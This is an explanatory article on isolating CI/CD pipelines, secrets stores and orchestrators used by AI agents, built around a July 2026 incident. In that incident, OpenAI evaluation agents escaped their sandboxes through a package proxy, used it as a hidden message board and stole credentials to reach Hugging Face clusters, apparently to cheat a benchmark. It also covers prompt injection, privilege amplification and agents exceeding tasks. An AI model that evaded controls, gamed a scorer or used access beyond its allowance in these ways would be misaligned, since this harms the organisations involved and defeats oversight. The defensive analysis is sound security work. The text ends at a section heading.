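# Isolating CI/CD pipelines, secrets stores and orchestration layers used by AI agents

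## Which systems do AI agents share, and what does each of them control?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it execute commands and call services. Companies use agents to fix code, run jobs and change server configurations. For much of this work, agents rely on automation that engineers first built for themselves. Continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipelines build, test and deploy software whenever code changes. Secrets stores hold passwords, keys and tokens and issue them to authorised programs. Orchestrators, of which Kubernetes is the best known, place programs on machines and manage them there. Isolating these systems means separating them and limiting access between them, so that an intruder who takes over one, or an agent that misuses one, cannot use it to reach everything else.

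### One change, from request to production

Suppose a customer reports that an online shop's checkout page rejects valid postcodes. The report becomes an issue, an entry in the task list attached to the shop's code repository, and a developer assigns it to an agent. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that GitHub's own coding agent then creates a branch (a separate line of work on the code) and opens a draft pull request (a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the main code). The agent pushes its edits to the branch as it works. Automations can also start the agent on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*.

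The repository host (here GitHub) controls which changes enter the code, and events on it trigger other systems. Everyone on the project uses it, and on a public project strangers can also open issues and propose changes.

The agent also needs a machine to work on. GitHub provides a temporary environment that runs on GitHub Actions, its pipeline service, so the agent is inside the pipeline system from the start. It works on a runner, the machine or container that executes a pipeline job. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on runners typically have a token for the repository, a shell, the ability to post comments that every contributor can read and, in some configurations, the ability to start further jobs.

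Once the edit is ready, the pipeline tests it and, after approval, deploys it. A workflow file in the repository defines which events start a job and which steps the job runs. The deployment job usually has much more authority than the agent's session. Elastic Security Labs' *CI/CD pipeline abuse* describes a typical deployment workflow as having cloud credentials, package publishing tokens, a container registry password and a repository token with write permission, all available at the same time. An agent in a tightly restricted container can trigger a job that runs with production credentials the agent never received, which Goel (2026) calls "privilege amplification" in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*.

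Many teams use the same pipeline service, and their jobs often run the same third-party tools. GitLab's *Pipeline security lessons from March supply chain incidents* (2026) describes an attack that spread through one such tool, the popular vulnerability scanner Trivy. Attackers used stolen credentials to alter Trivy, and the altered version collected secrets from the pipelines that ran it. One of those pipelines belonged to LiteLLM, a program that relays requests to language models, and the attackers used credentials from it to publish backdoored versions of LiteLLM.

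The runner needs software libraries to build the checkout program, but in a well-guarded network it isn't allowed to fetch them from the internet. It gets them from a package proxy, an internal server that fetches and caches outside packages. The proxy determines which copy of a library each build receives, and it has a connection to the outside that its clients lack. Those clients include build jobs, developers' laptops and the sandboxes in which agents work, so a flaw in the proxy can affect all of them. In July 2026, OpenAI's evaluation agents exploited a server of this kind to get past their network restrictions, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*.

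The deployment job now needs credentials to change production. It authenticates to the secrets store, which checks a policy and returns, for example, a database password or a cloud key that expires within an hour. Running applications and human operators use the same store. An ordinary client should be able to read only its own entries, but a store administrator can usually read or reassign all entries.

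Finally, the job sends the orchestrator a request to run five copies of the new checkout program. The orchestrator picks the machines, starts the containers, attaches the secrets and network settings they need, and replaces any copy that fails. It does this for every team whose programs run in the cluster (the group of machines it manages). Anyone who can give it instructions can choose what runs, where, and under whose identity. If the new version malfunctions, an engineer or another agent may inspect the cluster, often through an access broker, a service that opens connections to clusters or servers on behalf of users and programs. The broker needs standing permission to connect to all the clusters it serves.

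### Control planes and the workloads they govern

The checkout program is a workload, meaning that it does a job for somebody. The pipeline, the secrets store and the orchestrator are control planes, which determine what other systems run, who may access them or which credentials they receive. A component's blast radius is everything an intruder can read or change from it. An intruder in the checkout program can read and change whatever that program can, while an intruder in the orchestrator can replace both the checkout program and the payroll program.

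Whether a component is a workload or a control plane depends on its role, so a single product can contain both. A runner that executes one job is a workload, while the service that gives runners their jobs and credentials is a control plane. Access brokers and package proxies control less than the pipeline does, but they need similar care because so many workloads connect through them.

An agent is normally a workload too, but it gains some of a control plane's authority once it can edit the files that configure the control plane. Agents do edit those files. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents in the repository of Microsoft's .NET runtime. Every twelve hours, one agent investigates failed builds and files issues about them. A second reads the issues and attempts repairs. A third runs daily, assesses the work of the other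 two and proposes changes to their instructions. Those changes affect later runs only after human review.

Agents' changes to deployment files do not always get outside review, even though such changes can alter the checks that the rest of the pull request must pass. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, examined pull requests from June and July 2025 and found that about 4.5% of those by agents changed both application code and deployment files. Between 43% and 56% of that group, depending on the dataset, merged without outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes. The data are old for this field and cover only projects with more than 100 stars on GitHub.

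### How many pipelines contain agents

*Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents in 22.20% to 28.66% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026. In the projects sampled for *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), the share of commits (recorded changes) attributable to agents, excluding conventional bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Agents running on developers' laptops can also leave such traces, so neither figure measures how many agents run inside pipelines.

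The best source on how many repositories use coding agents in their workflows is *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026), which searched the workflow histories of about 196,000 active repositories in October 2026. Of these, 6,345 (about 3%) had at some point contained a workflow with a coding agent. The share was 7.9% among repositories less than a year old and 2.6% among older ones. Most of the current agent workflows review changes (38.4%) or sort incoming issues (34.4%), and only 5.7% write code. *GHAgentCI* estimates that 44% of adopting repositories drop their agent workflows within a year.

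Raw file counts are larger than the figures from Ogenrwot and colleagues. Isbarov and colleagues reported that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files referring to Anthropic's agent for GitHub Actions, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's. The two results are compatible because Ogenrwot and colleagues included only repositories with at least 300 commits and recent activity, while a code search also covers small and abandoned projects.

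Agents' work on infrastructure code, the files from which tools such as Terraform create networks, servers and access policies, has grown quickly. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, counted fewer than 100 agent pull requests a month to such files before May 2025. In May 2026 they counted 8,057 out of roughly 35,400, nearly a quarter. Most of the agent pull requests over the whole period came from developers' own accounts and could be identified only by traces in the commits, so an organisation that counts its agents by their accounts will miss them.

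Official advice is more cautious than this practice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Work on access policies and firewalls hardly fits that description. It is unclear how far companies follow the advice in private, because all the counts above come from public repositories. The counts also exclude agents that directly operate a secrets store or an orchestrator.

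### The limits engineers place on agents and other programs

Five measures recur in every design for containing a compromise.

Network segmentation divides a network into zones and permits only listed connections between them. For example, a checkout program may be allowed to reach its own database but nothing in the payroll zone. Segmentation controls which systems can connect but does little to control what passes over a permitted connection, so a service that both zones may use can still link them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that poor segmentation between agent environments lets a compromise in one spread to neighbouring environments. Security engineers call this spread from system to system lateral movement.

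Egress control limits which outside destinations a workload may contact. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists it as a mandatory control for coding agents, because without open internet access an intruder needs another exploit to send data out or control the machine remotely.

Under least privilege, each person or program receives only the permissions its task requires. An agent that sorts issues needs permission to read and label them, but not to change code. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 85% of the agent workflows that issues or comments can trigger restrict who may trigger them, but only 19% explicitly declare what the agent's token may do. The rest use the default set by the repository or its owner, which may be narrow or broad.

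Workload identity replaces stored passwords. The platform that runs a program issues a statement identifying it (such as "this is the deployment job of the checkout repository"), and the program exchanges that statement for a short-lived credential. Federated login between a pipeline and a cloud provider works this way. This leaves no permanent key on the disk to steal, but an attacker who controls the program while it runs can still request a credential as the program would.

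Sandboxing confines a process to certain files, system functions and network connections. NVIDIA's security team argues that the operating system has to enforce this. An agent's own software can inspect a command before it starts, but can't control what the command then does or which other programs it launches. Sandboxing an agent also doesn't confine the pipeline jobs it triggers, because they run outside the sandbox.

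Public files make it hard to tell how often agents in pipelines run under egress control or in a sandbox. Ogenrwot and colleagues examined 1,120 source files for GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that turns written instructions into recurring agent jobs. They found that 50.8% declared a custom network policy and 2.7% declared an explicit sandbox. These figures cover only what the files declare, and a workflow that declares nothing may still run under the platform's defaults.

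### How an agent becomes dangerous

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker redirects an agent by placing instructions in material it has to read, such as an issue or a proposed change, and the agent treats them as its own orders. Isbarov and colleagues ran real GitHub workflows with agents from four providers, assuming an attacker who can only submit content through public interfaces. Each provider's agent failed against at least one high-severity attack. The tests covered only set-ups in which an outsider's contribution starts the agent without a maintainer's approval. In Goel's much smaller experiment, with a single model and ten runs per scenario, the agent behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs when a repository file contained injected instructions and no defence was in place.

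An attacker can also steal the agent's credentials without compromising the agent itself. The model's training to refuse harmful requests then offers no protection, because the attacker calls the services directly under the agent's name, and the logs record the activity under a trusted identity. The directorate's guidance attributes this risk to keys that never change, that several agents share or that organisations protect poorly. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports a campaign in November 2026 in which an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to plant malware in tens of thousands of repositories. The malware ran in more than 1,800 of them and sent pipeline secrets and cloud credentials to the attacker.

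Attackers may use agents too. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes a case, disclosed by Microsoft the same month, in which an attacker's agent found one leaked application secret in public code. The agent used the secret to sign in to Microsoft's identity service as that application, which gave it access to a secrets store. It was taking data out five minutes after the search began.

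An agent can also exceed its task with no attacker involved. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant asked to book gym classes. It changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, removed another customer from a waiting list, and could not undo it. SC Media's roundup describes a more serious case from an evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The agent's setup instructions named a package that did not exist, and the agent published a malicious package to the public Python index. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one that belonged to a security vendor. The vendor's scanner exposed credentials in the process, and the agent used them to enter the vendor's infrastructure.

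Each case needs a different form of prevention. Filtering an agent's input does not stop someone from using a stolen token, and replacing tokens frequently does not stop an agent from misusing a valid one. A better-behaved model helps against injection and overreach, but not against a thief who uses a stolen token without running the model.

In the secrets store, though, all of these look the same at first, because each involves a recognised identity making a request that policy permits. Responders may need hours to learn which they are facing, and one can turn into another. For example, an injected instruction can make an agent reveal its token, which somebody else then uses. So engineers plan containment around what the identity can reach, whatever the cause. They also have to plan for agents that persist. Goel's analysis treats agents as "benign but fallible", which suits accidents and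 injected text, but controls that stop only careless mistakes would not have contained the Mythos 5 agent, which went on from one system to the next once it had working credentials.

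## Why does containing the rest of the network depend on these systems?

Engineers can work out how far an intruder would get by drawing the network as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a system, such as a service, a runner or a secrets store. An arrow runs from system A to system B if someone who controls A can use it to read or change B. That requires a connection that the firewall permits. It also requires a credential that B accepts, unless B has a flaw or doesn't check its callers.

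The blast radius of A is then every system an intruder can reach from A by following arrows, in any number of steps. Intruders also collect credentials on the way, and a key found on one machine may work only from another that has the right connection. So the reliable method is to start with the compromised system, add everything it can open and the credentials stored there, and repeat until a round adds nothing new.

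An attacker needs only one open route to a secrets store to steal credentials. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against credential and key stores, but the agents still read one secret object containing 136 keys, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

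An ordinary service can affect few other systems. A checkout program, for example, can change its own database and perhaps send requests to a payment company. An orchestrator can change every workload it runs, and a pipeline can change every environment it deploys to. A secrets store may never connect to the payroll database, but whoever controls the store can read that database's password. Firewalls have to allow these systems' traffic, because otherwise nobody could deploy programs or give them passwords.

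Ordinary workloads also connect to the control planes all day. Such a connection is dangerous only if the control plane lets the caller do more than its own work requires. For example, a secrets store adds little to the checkout job's blast radius if it gives the job only the checkout password, but extends it to nearly everything if it returns any password the job requests.

The blog post *everyone took the wrong lesson from the hugging face breach* summarizes the idea as "your credential graph is the blast radius". It describes an intrusion as the product of four factors: an untrusted file, a program that will execute something in it, the authority of the machine where that happens, and the credentials within reach. The multiplication is figurative, but it implies that eliminating any one factor prevents the intrusion. A company that can't keep hostile files out can still reduce the credentials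 within reach.

### Four clusters and one broker credential

Suppose a company runs 200 services in four clusters of 50, with firewalls that block all traffic between clusters. Agents investigate faults in any cluster through an access broker, which uses one administrator credential that all four clusters accept. An attacker plants instructions in an error report, and an agent job in the first cluster follows them and obtains the broker's credential. The firewalls allow the job to contact the broker and the broker to contact the clusters, so the attacker can now change all 200 services.

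If each cluster accepts a different credential, one stolen credential gives access to 50 services. Dividing each cluster into ten namespaces (named partitions inside a Kubernetes cluster) of five services, and giving each namespace its own credential, reduces that number to five.

| What one credential opens | Credentials in use | Services reached with firewalls between clusters | Services reached without them |
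|---|---|---|---|
| All four clusters | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| One cluster | 4 | 50 | 50 |
| One namespace | 40 | 5 | 5 |

The two right-hand columns are identical because the attacker goes through the broker, and the firewalls have to allow that traffic. Without the firewalls, the job could also send traffic directly to the other clusters, but their services would refuse it because it would lack a valid credential. This assumes that every service checks its callers and has no exploitable flaw. Real services often skip the check or have such a flaw, and then the firewalls do reduce the total.

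The figure of five holds only if the job can obtain no credential but its own namespace's and the five services hold no keys to services elsewhere. If the broker or the secrets store will give the job any of the forty credentials, the figure is 200 again. An intruder who steals three namespace credentials reaches 15 services. One who takes over the broker still reaches all 200, however finely the company has divided the credentials, unless it has divided the broker too.

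The count also gives every service equal weight. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, classifies an agent's potential failure as an anomaly, an annoyance, a data exposure or a true incident. By that measure, a five-service namespace that includes the payment database may matter more than 50 test services.

An incident close to the case in the top row has happened at Hugging Face. The security vendor AuthMind reports that a connector there used one credential across clusters, which gave the intruding agent administrator rights on two of them within a second.

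### How a pipeline amplifies an agent's privileges

The agent in the example had to steal a credential. An agent connected to a pipeline may not need to, because it can already reach production through a pipeline job.

Goel describes several ways this route opens. An agent can usually read the logs of the jobs it starts, and a failed job may print a token there. An agent can write a script and then start the workflow that runs it, so its own commands execute with the deployment job's credentials. It can also start workflows in an order that avoids the approval a person normally gives before a deployment. All of this works even when every component functions as intended, so patching software does not close the route.

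Goel's experiment gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, one of which ran a pipeline. With no defences in place, pipeline scripts sent secrets out in all ten runs of one scenario. In another, the agent accessed secrets stored in environment variables, settings that every program in the session can read, in all ten runs. In a simpler scenario, the task needed only file access, but the agent used a command shell in four of ten runs. With so few runs, a true rate of about 70% could still produce ten out of ten. GPT-5.1 is also well behind current models. The experiment shows that secrets can leak through an agent's pipeline tool, but a company can't use it to estimate how often its own agents would leak them this way.

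### What agents add to the graph

An ordinary program has permissions that somebody chose for one fixed task, but an agent tends to start with whatever permissions its environment contains, which Goel calls ambient authority. In one of Goel's scenarios, an assistant serves a whole company and can read all its source code. An employee without access to a repository can ask the assistant to fetch something from it, so every employee can reach every repository through the assistant.

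The accounts that agents inherit access from often have powerful permissions at all times. O'Reilly cites a January 2026 survey of 500 American security practitioners by CyberArk, which sells access management software. Only 1% had fully adopted just-in-time access, which grants administrator rights for the length of a task. In the same survey, 91% reported that at least half of their organisation's privileged access was permanently on.

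Agents also read untrusted text in the same environment that holds their secrets. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar uses programmer Simon Willison's term for an agent that can read private data, processes untrusted content and can communicate externally. On the graph, prompt injection adds an arrow from the public to such an agent. A firewall that inspects connections can't detect the injection because the text arrives as an ordinary issue or web page. At the time of writing, McKerchar considered the threat still mostly theoretical, with research demonstrations as the best-known cases, but also cited a Google study of public web pages in which malicious injection attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

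Companies run many copies of an agent, and the copies often share a credential. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that many of OpenAI's evaluation agents logged in to a package proxy as the same user, so the proxy could not tell them apart. A shared credential is also more likely to be stolen, because an intruder can get it from any copy. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of compromise in a given month, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of a thousand copies is compromised is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Separate credentials would leave that chance unchanged, but the intruder would gain only one copy's access. Responders could also revoke that credential without stopping the other 999 copies.

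A faster intruder can explore more of the graph. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, estimates that AI attackers gain higher privileges and move between systems about 47 times as fast as the human benchmark. At that rate, eight hours of human work takes about ten minutes. The estimate is rough and combines research from three organisations. Companies have long relied on human intruders running out of time before trying every route, so they seldom saw the worst case, in which an intruder reaches the full blast radius. When an agent tries every credential it finds, a typical intrusion comes closer to that worst case.

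### Routes through a permitted service

The blast radius depends on whole routes through the network, but a firewall rule checks only one connection at a time. Suppose a policy blocks agent jobs from contacting the internet but lets them contact a package proxy that has internet access. The jobs then have a transitive path to the internet if they can make the proxy send requests to destinations they choose. The proxy might allow this by design, because of a loose configuration, or because of a flaw. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's evaluation agents escaped by such a path in an hour, through a proxy that was the only service on the permitted list.

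*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security firms, argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. In this design, the agent only requests actions, and a separate component called the reference monitor checks each request against a written policy before the action runs. This protects the network only if no request can bypass the monitor, a condition known as complete mediation.

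The package proxy broke that condition. The network restrictions covered the agents' direct connections, but the proxy could make outbound requests for them that the policy would have forbidden. The agents could also read from and write to the proxy, so sandboxes with no connection to each other could exchange messages through it. Closing the proxy's route to the internet would not have stopped these exchanges.

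The paper also examines eleven earlier attacks on agents, in all of which information went somewhere it should not have. In one, the coding agent Claude Code asked for a person's approval before most commands that could send data out, but not before a simple network test. The test caused name lookups that could carry keys to an outside server through the company's name service, which was permitted to relay them. The researchers chose the eleven cases to support their position, and they claim only that established principles could have prevented the attacks.

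To find transitive paths in advance, an engineer therefore has to check what each service on an agent's permitted list can contact and what it will do at a caller's request. If a service can contact a system and will do so at a caller's request, that system belongs in the agent's blast radius, even if the agent has no direct connection to it.

### Does a barrier make the attack impossible or only tedious?

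Removing paths between systems takes effort, so companies have often settled for making them harder to follow. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) argues that this is much less effective against AI attackers, which can grind through tedious steps. The post lists extra hops between machines, rate limits, unusual port numbers and login codes sent by text message as measures that only add friction. It recommends credentials tied to hardware, tokens that expire, and "network paths that do not exist" instead.

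The following month Anthropic published a longer framework, introduced in *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026). Zero trust means checking every request as if the intruder were already inside. The newsletter *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* quotes a design test from the framework: "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" In the 200-service example, requiring all broker traffic to pass through one more server just makes the attack tedious. If three of the four clusters do not recognise a credential, using it to enter them is impossible.

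Some measures on Anthropic's preferred list only partly pass the test. A stolen token is useless once it expires, but if it lasts an hour, an intruder has up to an hour to use it. In the leaked-secret case that Microsoft disclosed, the attacker's agent was taking data out after five minutes. How much an intruder can do before the token expires depends on what it gives access to.

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* doubts the test for a different reason. Model providers charge for all the text their models process, so an attacker has to pay for its agent to keep trying. That is true of attackers who use their own accounts, but when an attacker hijacks an agent inside a company's pipeline, the company pays. Rate limits are a better argument for friction, because a limit of ten attempts an hour holds a fast attacker to the same ten as a slow one. The delay is worth little unless someone is watching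 and can respond.

*Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents* (Abrams, 2026) presents microsegmentation, which puts separate network rules around each workload or process, as an absolute barrier. Abrams works for Akamai, which sells it. The claim holds for connections that nobody needs, since the rules remove them, but not for the broker's connections to the four clusters, which the company needs and the rules would therefore permit. Anthropic calls network segmentation "a backstop" and recommends that each service identify its callers and accept only those its policy names. Under that policy, a compromised build server couldn't query a production database directly, though it might still start a deployment job that can.

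### Would a sandbox around each agent be enough?

A sandbox removes some of an agent's paths to other systems, and a sandbox with no outgoing paths would contain any agent that could not break out of it. If the danger starts with the agent, confining it seems simpler than rebuilding the systems around it.

But such an agent couldn't do the work companies want from it, which includes pushing code, starting tests and reading logs. Each of those tasks needs a service and a credential. McKerchar notes that a sandbox doesn't protect against abuse of the tools and credentials an agent needs for its job, and that trial projects fail when the restrictions leave the agent nothing useful to do. In the 200-service example, the broker credential would have opened every service even if the agent job had run in a flawless sandbox.

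Sandboxes also have flaws, and some critics conclude that no outside barrier will hold a sufficiently capable model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the July 2026 failures came from shared services that no one's checks covered, so they do not show that containment cannot work. It adds that if enforcement stays correct, narrowing a policy's list of permitted actions never allows something the old list excluded, a guarantee that a model's good behaviour lacks. Likewise, deleting an arrow from the graph can leave a blast radius unchanged but can't enlarge it.

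That reply depends on correct enforcement, which the paper concedes is hard to build when containment relies on large, general-purpose services. A package proxy with many features gives a capable agent many places to look for a flaw. The critics are therefore right that a company should not rely on only one barrier. Dividing the control planes limits the loss when a barrier fails, because an agent that gets out finds credentials for five services instead of 200.

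### Is this only ordinary security?

Nothing in the graph is specific to AI. Horatau, a security engineer, argues the same about the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI put a shared service with internet access inside the boundary that was supposed to isolate its agents. He considers this a classic segregation failure that most mid-size organisations would recognise in their own networks. Browser makers have assumed for years that their sandboxes will eventually fail, and plan for it.

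Others agree in part. The SANS Institute found the defence in the incident uncomfortably ordinary. It consisted of the standard playbook, carried out faster and at greater scale, plus a few new capabilities. iximiuz Labs, a training site for engineers, recommends "the same old tricks, but potentially exercised more thoroughly". In a paper on agent security for enterprises, OpenAI says the underlying concepts should be familiar to security leaders, although the industry is still extending many of the frameworks to agents.

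The objection is largely correct about the remedies. Engineers already know how to split a credential by cluster, and this works whether the thief is a person, a script or a model. The CyberArk survey suggests that most companies have yet to finish this work.

The objection is weaker when applied to how companies decide what to permit. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can accept or refuse them at installation. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, often with details missing, and fills them in from documents it reads as it works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds no established way to turn such a request into an exact set of permissions. It describes letting a second model decide as unreliable, since an attacker can mislead that model too. It's also hard to tell where an instruction came from once the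 agent has read it, whereas a browser can usually identify which site supplied a script.

Horatau attributes the incident to both the model and its environment. A conventional build job would not have searched the proxy for a way out when a download failed. Engineers can estimate the likely damage from an ordinary job by looking at what it is written to do, but they have to assume that an agent may try anything its credentials allow. They therefore have to set the limits in the systems that issue and accept those credentials.

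## What did the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 show?

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it without the usual safety filters to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. No outsider directed them. At both companies, the agents had to exploit software flaws to get started, but much of their later access came from shared services and credentials that worked on more than one system.

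The agents were trying to score well. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat by an agent that had guessed where the benchmark's solutions might be. METR, which evaluates AI models, read the agents' transcripts and differed slightly, concluding in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

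Most of what is known comes from the two companies. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and published a detailed timeline on July 27, and OpenAI released a technical report on August 26. For METR's review, two of its staff members and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The review covered the agents' behaviour up to July 13. It did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its findings, but it was one of the experts working on the company's response.

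Some evidence also comes from outside the two companies. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, describes 544 files that the agents left in two public repositories. A threat intelligence team retrieved 510 of them. The agents uploaded the files over eight and a half hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, but they gained most of their access during that shorter period.

### A package proxy becomes the way out

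OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection. They got software packages through Artifactory, a package proxy made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Some workloads could also reach websites through a centrally controlled web cache. Many sandboxes shared an Artifactory credential that let them write files to the proxy as well as download from it.

According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file in the proxy on April 20. On May 12, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note there asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the proxy became a message board between sandboxes that were not permitted to connect to each other. The agents could do this because they shared a credential, and they did not need to exploit a software flaw. By May 26, agents had also found a flaw that let them use the proxy to fetch outside addresses.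 Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run used another flaw, in an old part of the proxy's login system, to turn the shared credential into an administrator token. They created administrator accounts, and three days later they were running their own commands inside the proxy.

On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the proxy to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several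 warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response.

The agents kept control of the proxy for another week, until their heavy traffic brought it down late on July 4. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised account and extensions that could run commands. A security alert had already shown the compromise eight days before the outage. The responders took the proxy offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

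A rebuilt proxy came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. New workloads no longer received the shared credential, and OpenAI had blocked the vulnerable paths and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and at 00:06 on July 8 an agent reached a public website through the proxy, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt proxy came online.

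The rebuild helped at first. Agents tried to become administrators of the new proxy and failed, and they did not succeed again until July 13. But the proxy could still fetch outside material for the sandboxes, so the next flaw in how it handled their requests reopened the route. It also still answered some callers without credentials, and OpenAI does not mention giving each sandbox its own identity. The responders had repaired the known flaws but left the transitive path in place. There were also more flaws to find. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to Artifactory release notes that credit OpenAI with eight separate vulnerabilities.

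Replacing the server did not change the models either. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traces the agents' behaviour to May. The research model had been in training while the old message board and internet route existed. Its agents set up a new board on the rebuilt proxy within 16 hours of the first connection to the internet.

On July 9, an agent gained control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the proxy.

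Starting the same day, an agent also got the proxy to store a container image (a packaged program ready to run) that the agent had chosen, under the name of a trusted image. Any workload that relied on the proxy for the trusted image could then have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any did, but it does not say that a control prevented it.

### From one worker to several clusters

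Once on the internet, the agents took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had published without a login, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens left in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The tokens let the agents upload files.

Hugging Face lets users upload datasets, which workers in its production environment open and process. On July 11, a hostile dataset caused a worker to return its own settings, including production credentials. At 16:07 UTC, another dataset caused a worker to run a command. By OpenAI's count, agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

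A worker that opens strangers' files is likely to be compromised eventually, so it should have very little authority, but these workers could obtain a great deal. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, which relays Hugging Face's timeline, describes how the agent requested 24-hour tokens for the storage driver, the component that attaches disks to programs. The driver's role allowed it to create pods (the groups of containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit) anywhere in the cluster, far more than attaching disks requires. The agent used that permission to start a pod with access to the underlying machine's files, which gave it control of the machine. It then spread to eleven machines, with pods that restarted themselves.

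An admission policy, a rule that the orchestrator applies to each new workload before starting it, could have stopped this by refusing any pod that asked for access to the host. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* notes that Hugging Face listed the lack of such a policy and the storage driver's overly permissive role among its own mistakes.

The agent then read the cluster's secret objects, where Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys. One of them held 136 keys. Both trackr.live and Tailscale, which supplies Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), take that number from Hugging Face's timeline, while OpenAI's report gives no count. A single read permission gave access to everything in the object, so it was in effect a small secrets store without internal divisions.

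One of the 136 was a reusable key for adding CI machines to the VPN. OpenAI dates the key's theft to 20:18 on July 11 and the agents' entry to the VPN to 22:59 on July 12, so a key that expired within a day would have been useless by then. The VPN worked as configured when it admitted a machine with a valid key. Less than two hours after joining, the agents were downloading source code that Hugging Face's network rules kept from outsiders, and they copied four private repositories in total.

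The widest access came from the access broker. Its connector used a single credential that worked on several clusters, and Kubernetes treated anyone who presented it as a member of a built-in group of administrators with unrestricted access. Delinea quotes Hugging Face as saying "we had wrongly provisioned that broker".

OpenAI says it took under 13 hours to get from code execution on one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters. The first command ran at 16:07 on Saturday, so the escalation was complete by about 5 a.m. on Sunday. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that 7,677 (44%) of the 17,613 actions Hugging Face recovered from July 9 to 13 took place that Saturday.

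### Where the companies' accounts differ

The two companies agree on the general course of the intrusion but describe the access to clusters and the VPN differently.

| Point | Accounts based on Hugging Face's timeline | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator access | Two clusters within one second (trackr.live) | Administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, which the agent used to read its inventory |
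| Full access to a host machine | On the first cluster, then on eleven machines (trackr.live) | On at least one production machine, and through a pod in a connected sandbox cluster |
| Machines that joined the VPN | 181 (Tailscale) | One outside environment, the application hosted at Modal |

The accounts may differ partly because Hugging Face is describing what the credential permitted and OpenAI is describing what its agents did with it. A credential with full rights gives its holder control of a cluster, even if the holder uses it only to list what the cluster contains. The VPN figures could also be compatible, because one environment can register many times with a reusable key.

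For isolation design, the access a credential permits matters more than what the agent did with it, because permitted access determines what the next intruder could do. OpenAI also reports that the agent used the broker's credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. It does not report how many of them would have accepted the credential, so the blast radius may have been larger than either account describes.

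### July 19: agents alter OpenAI's own network boundary

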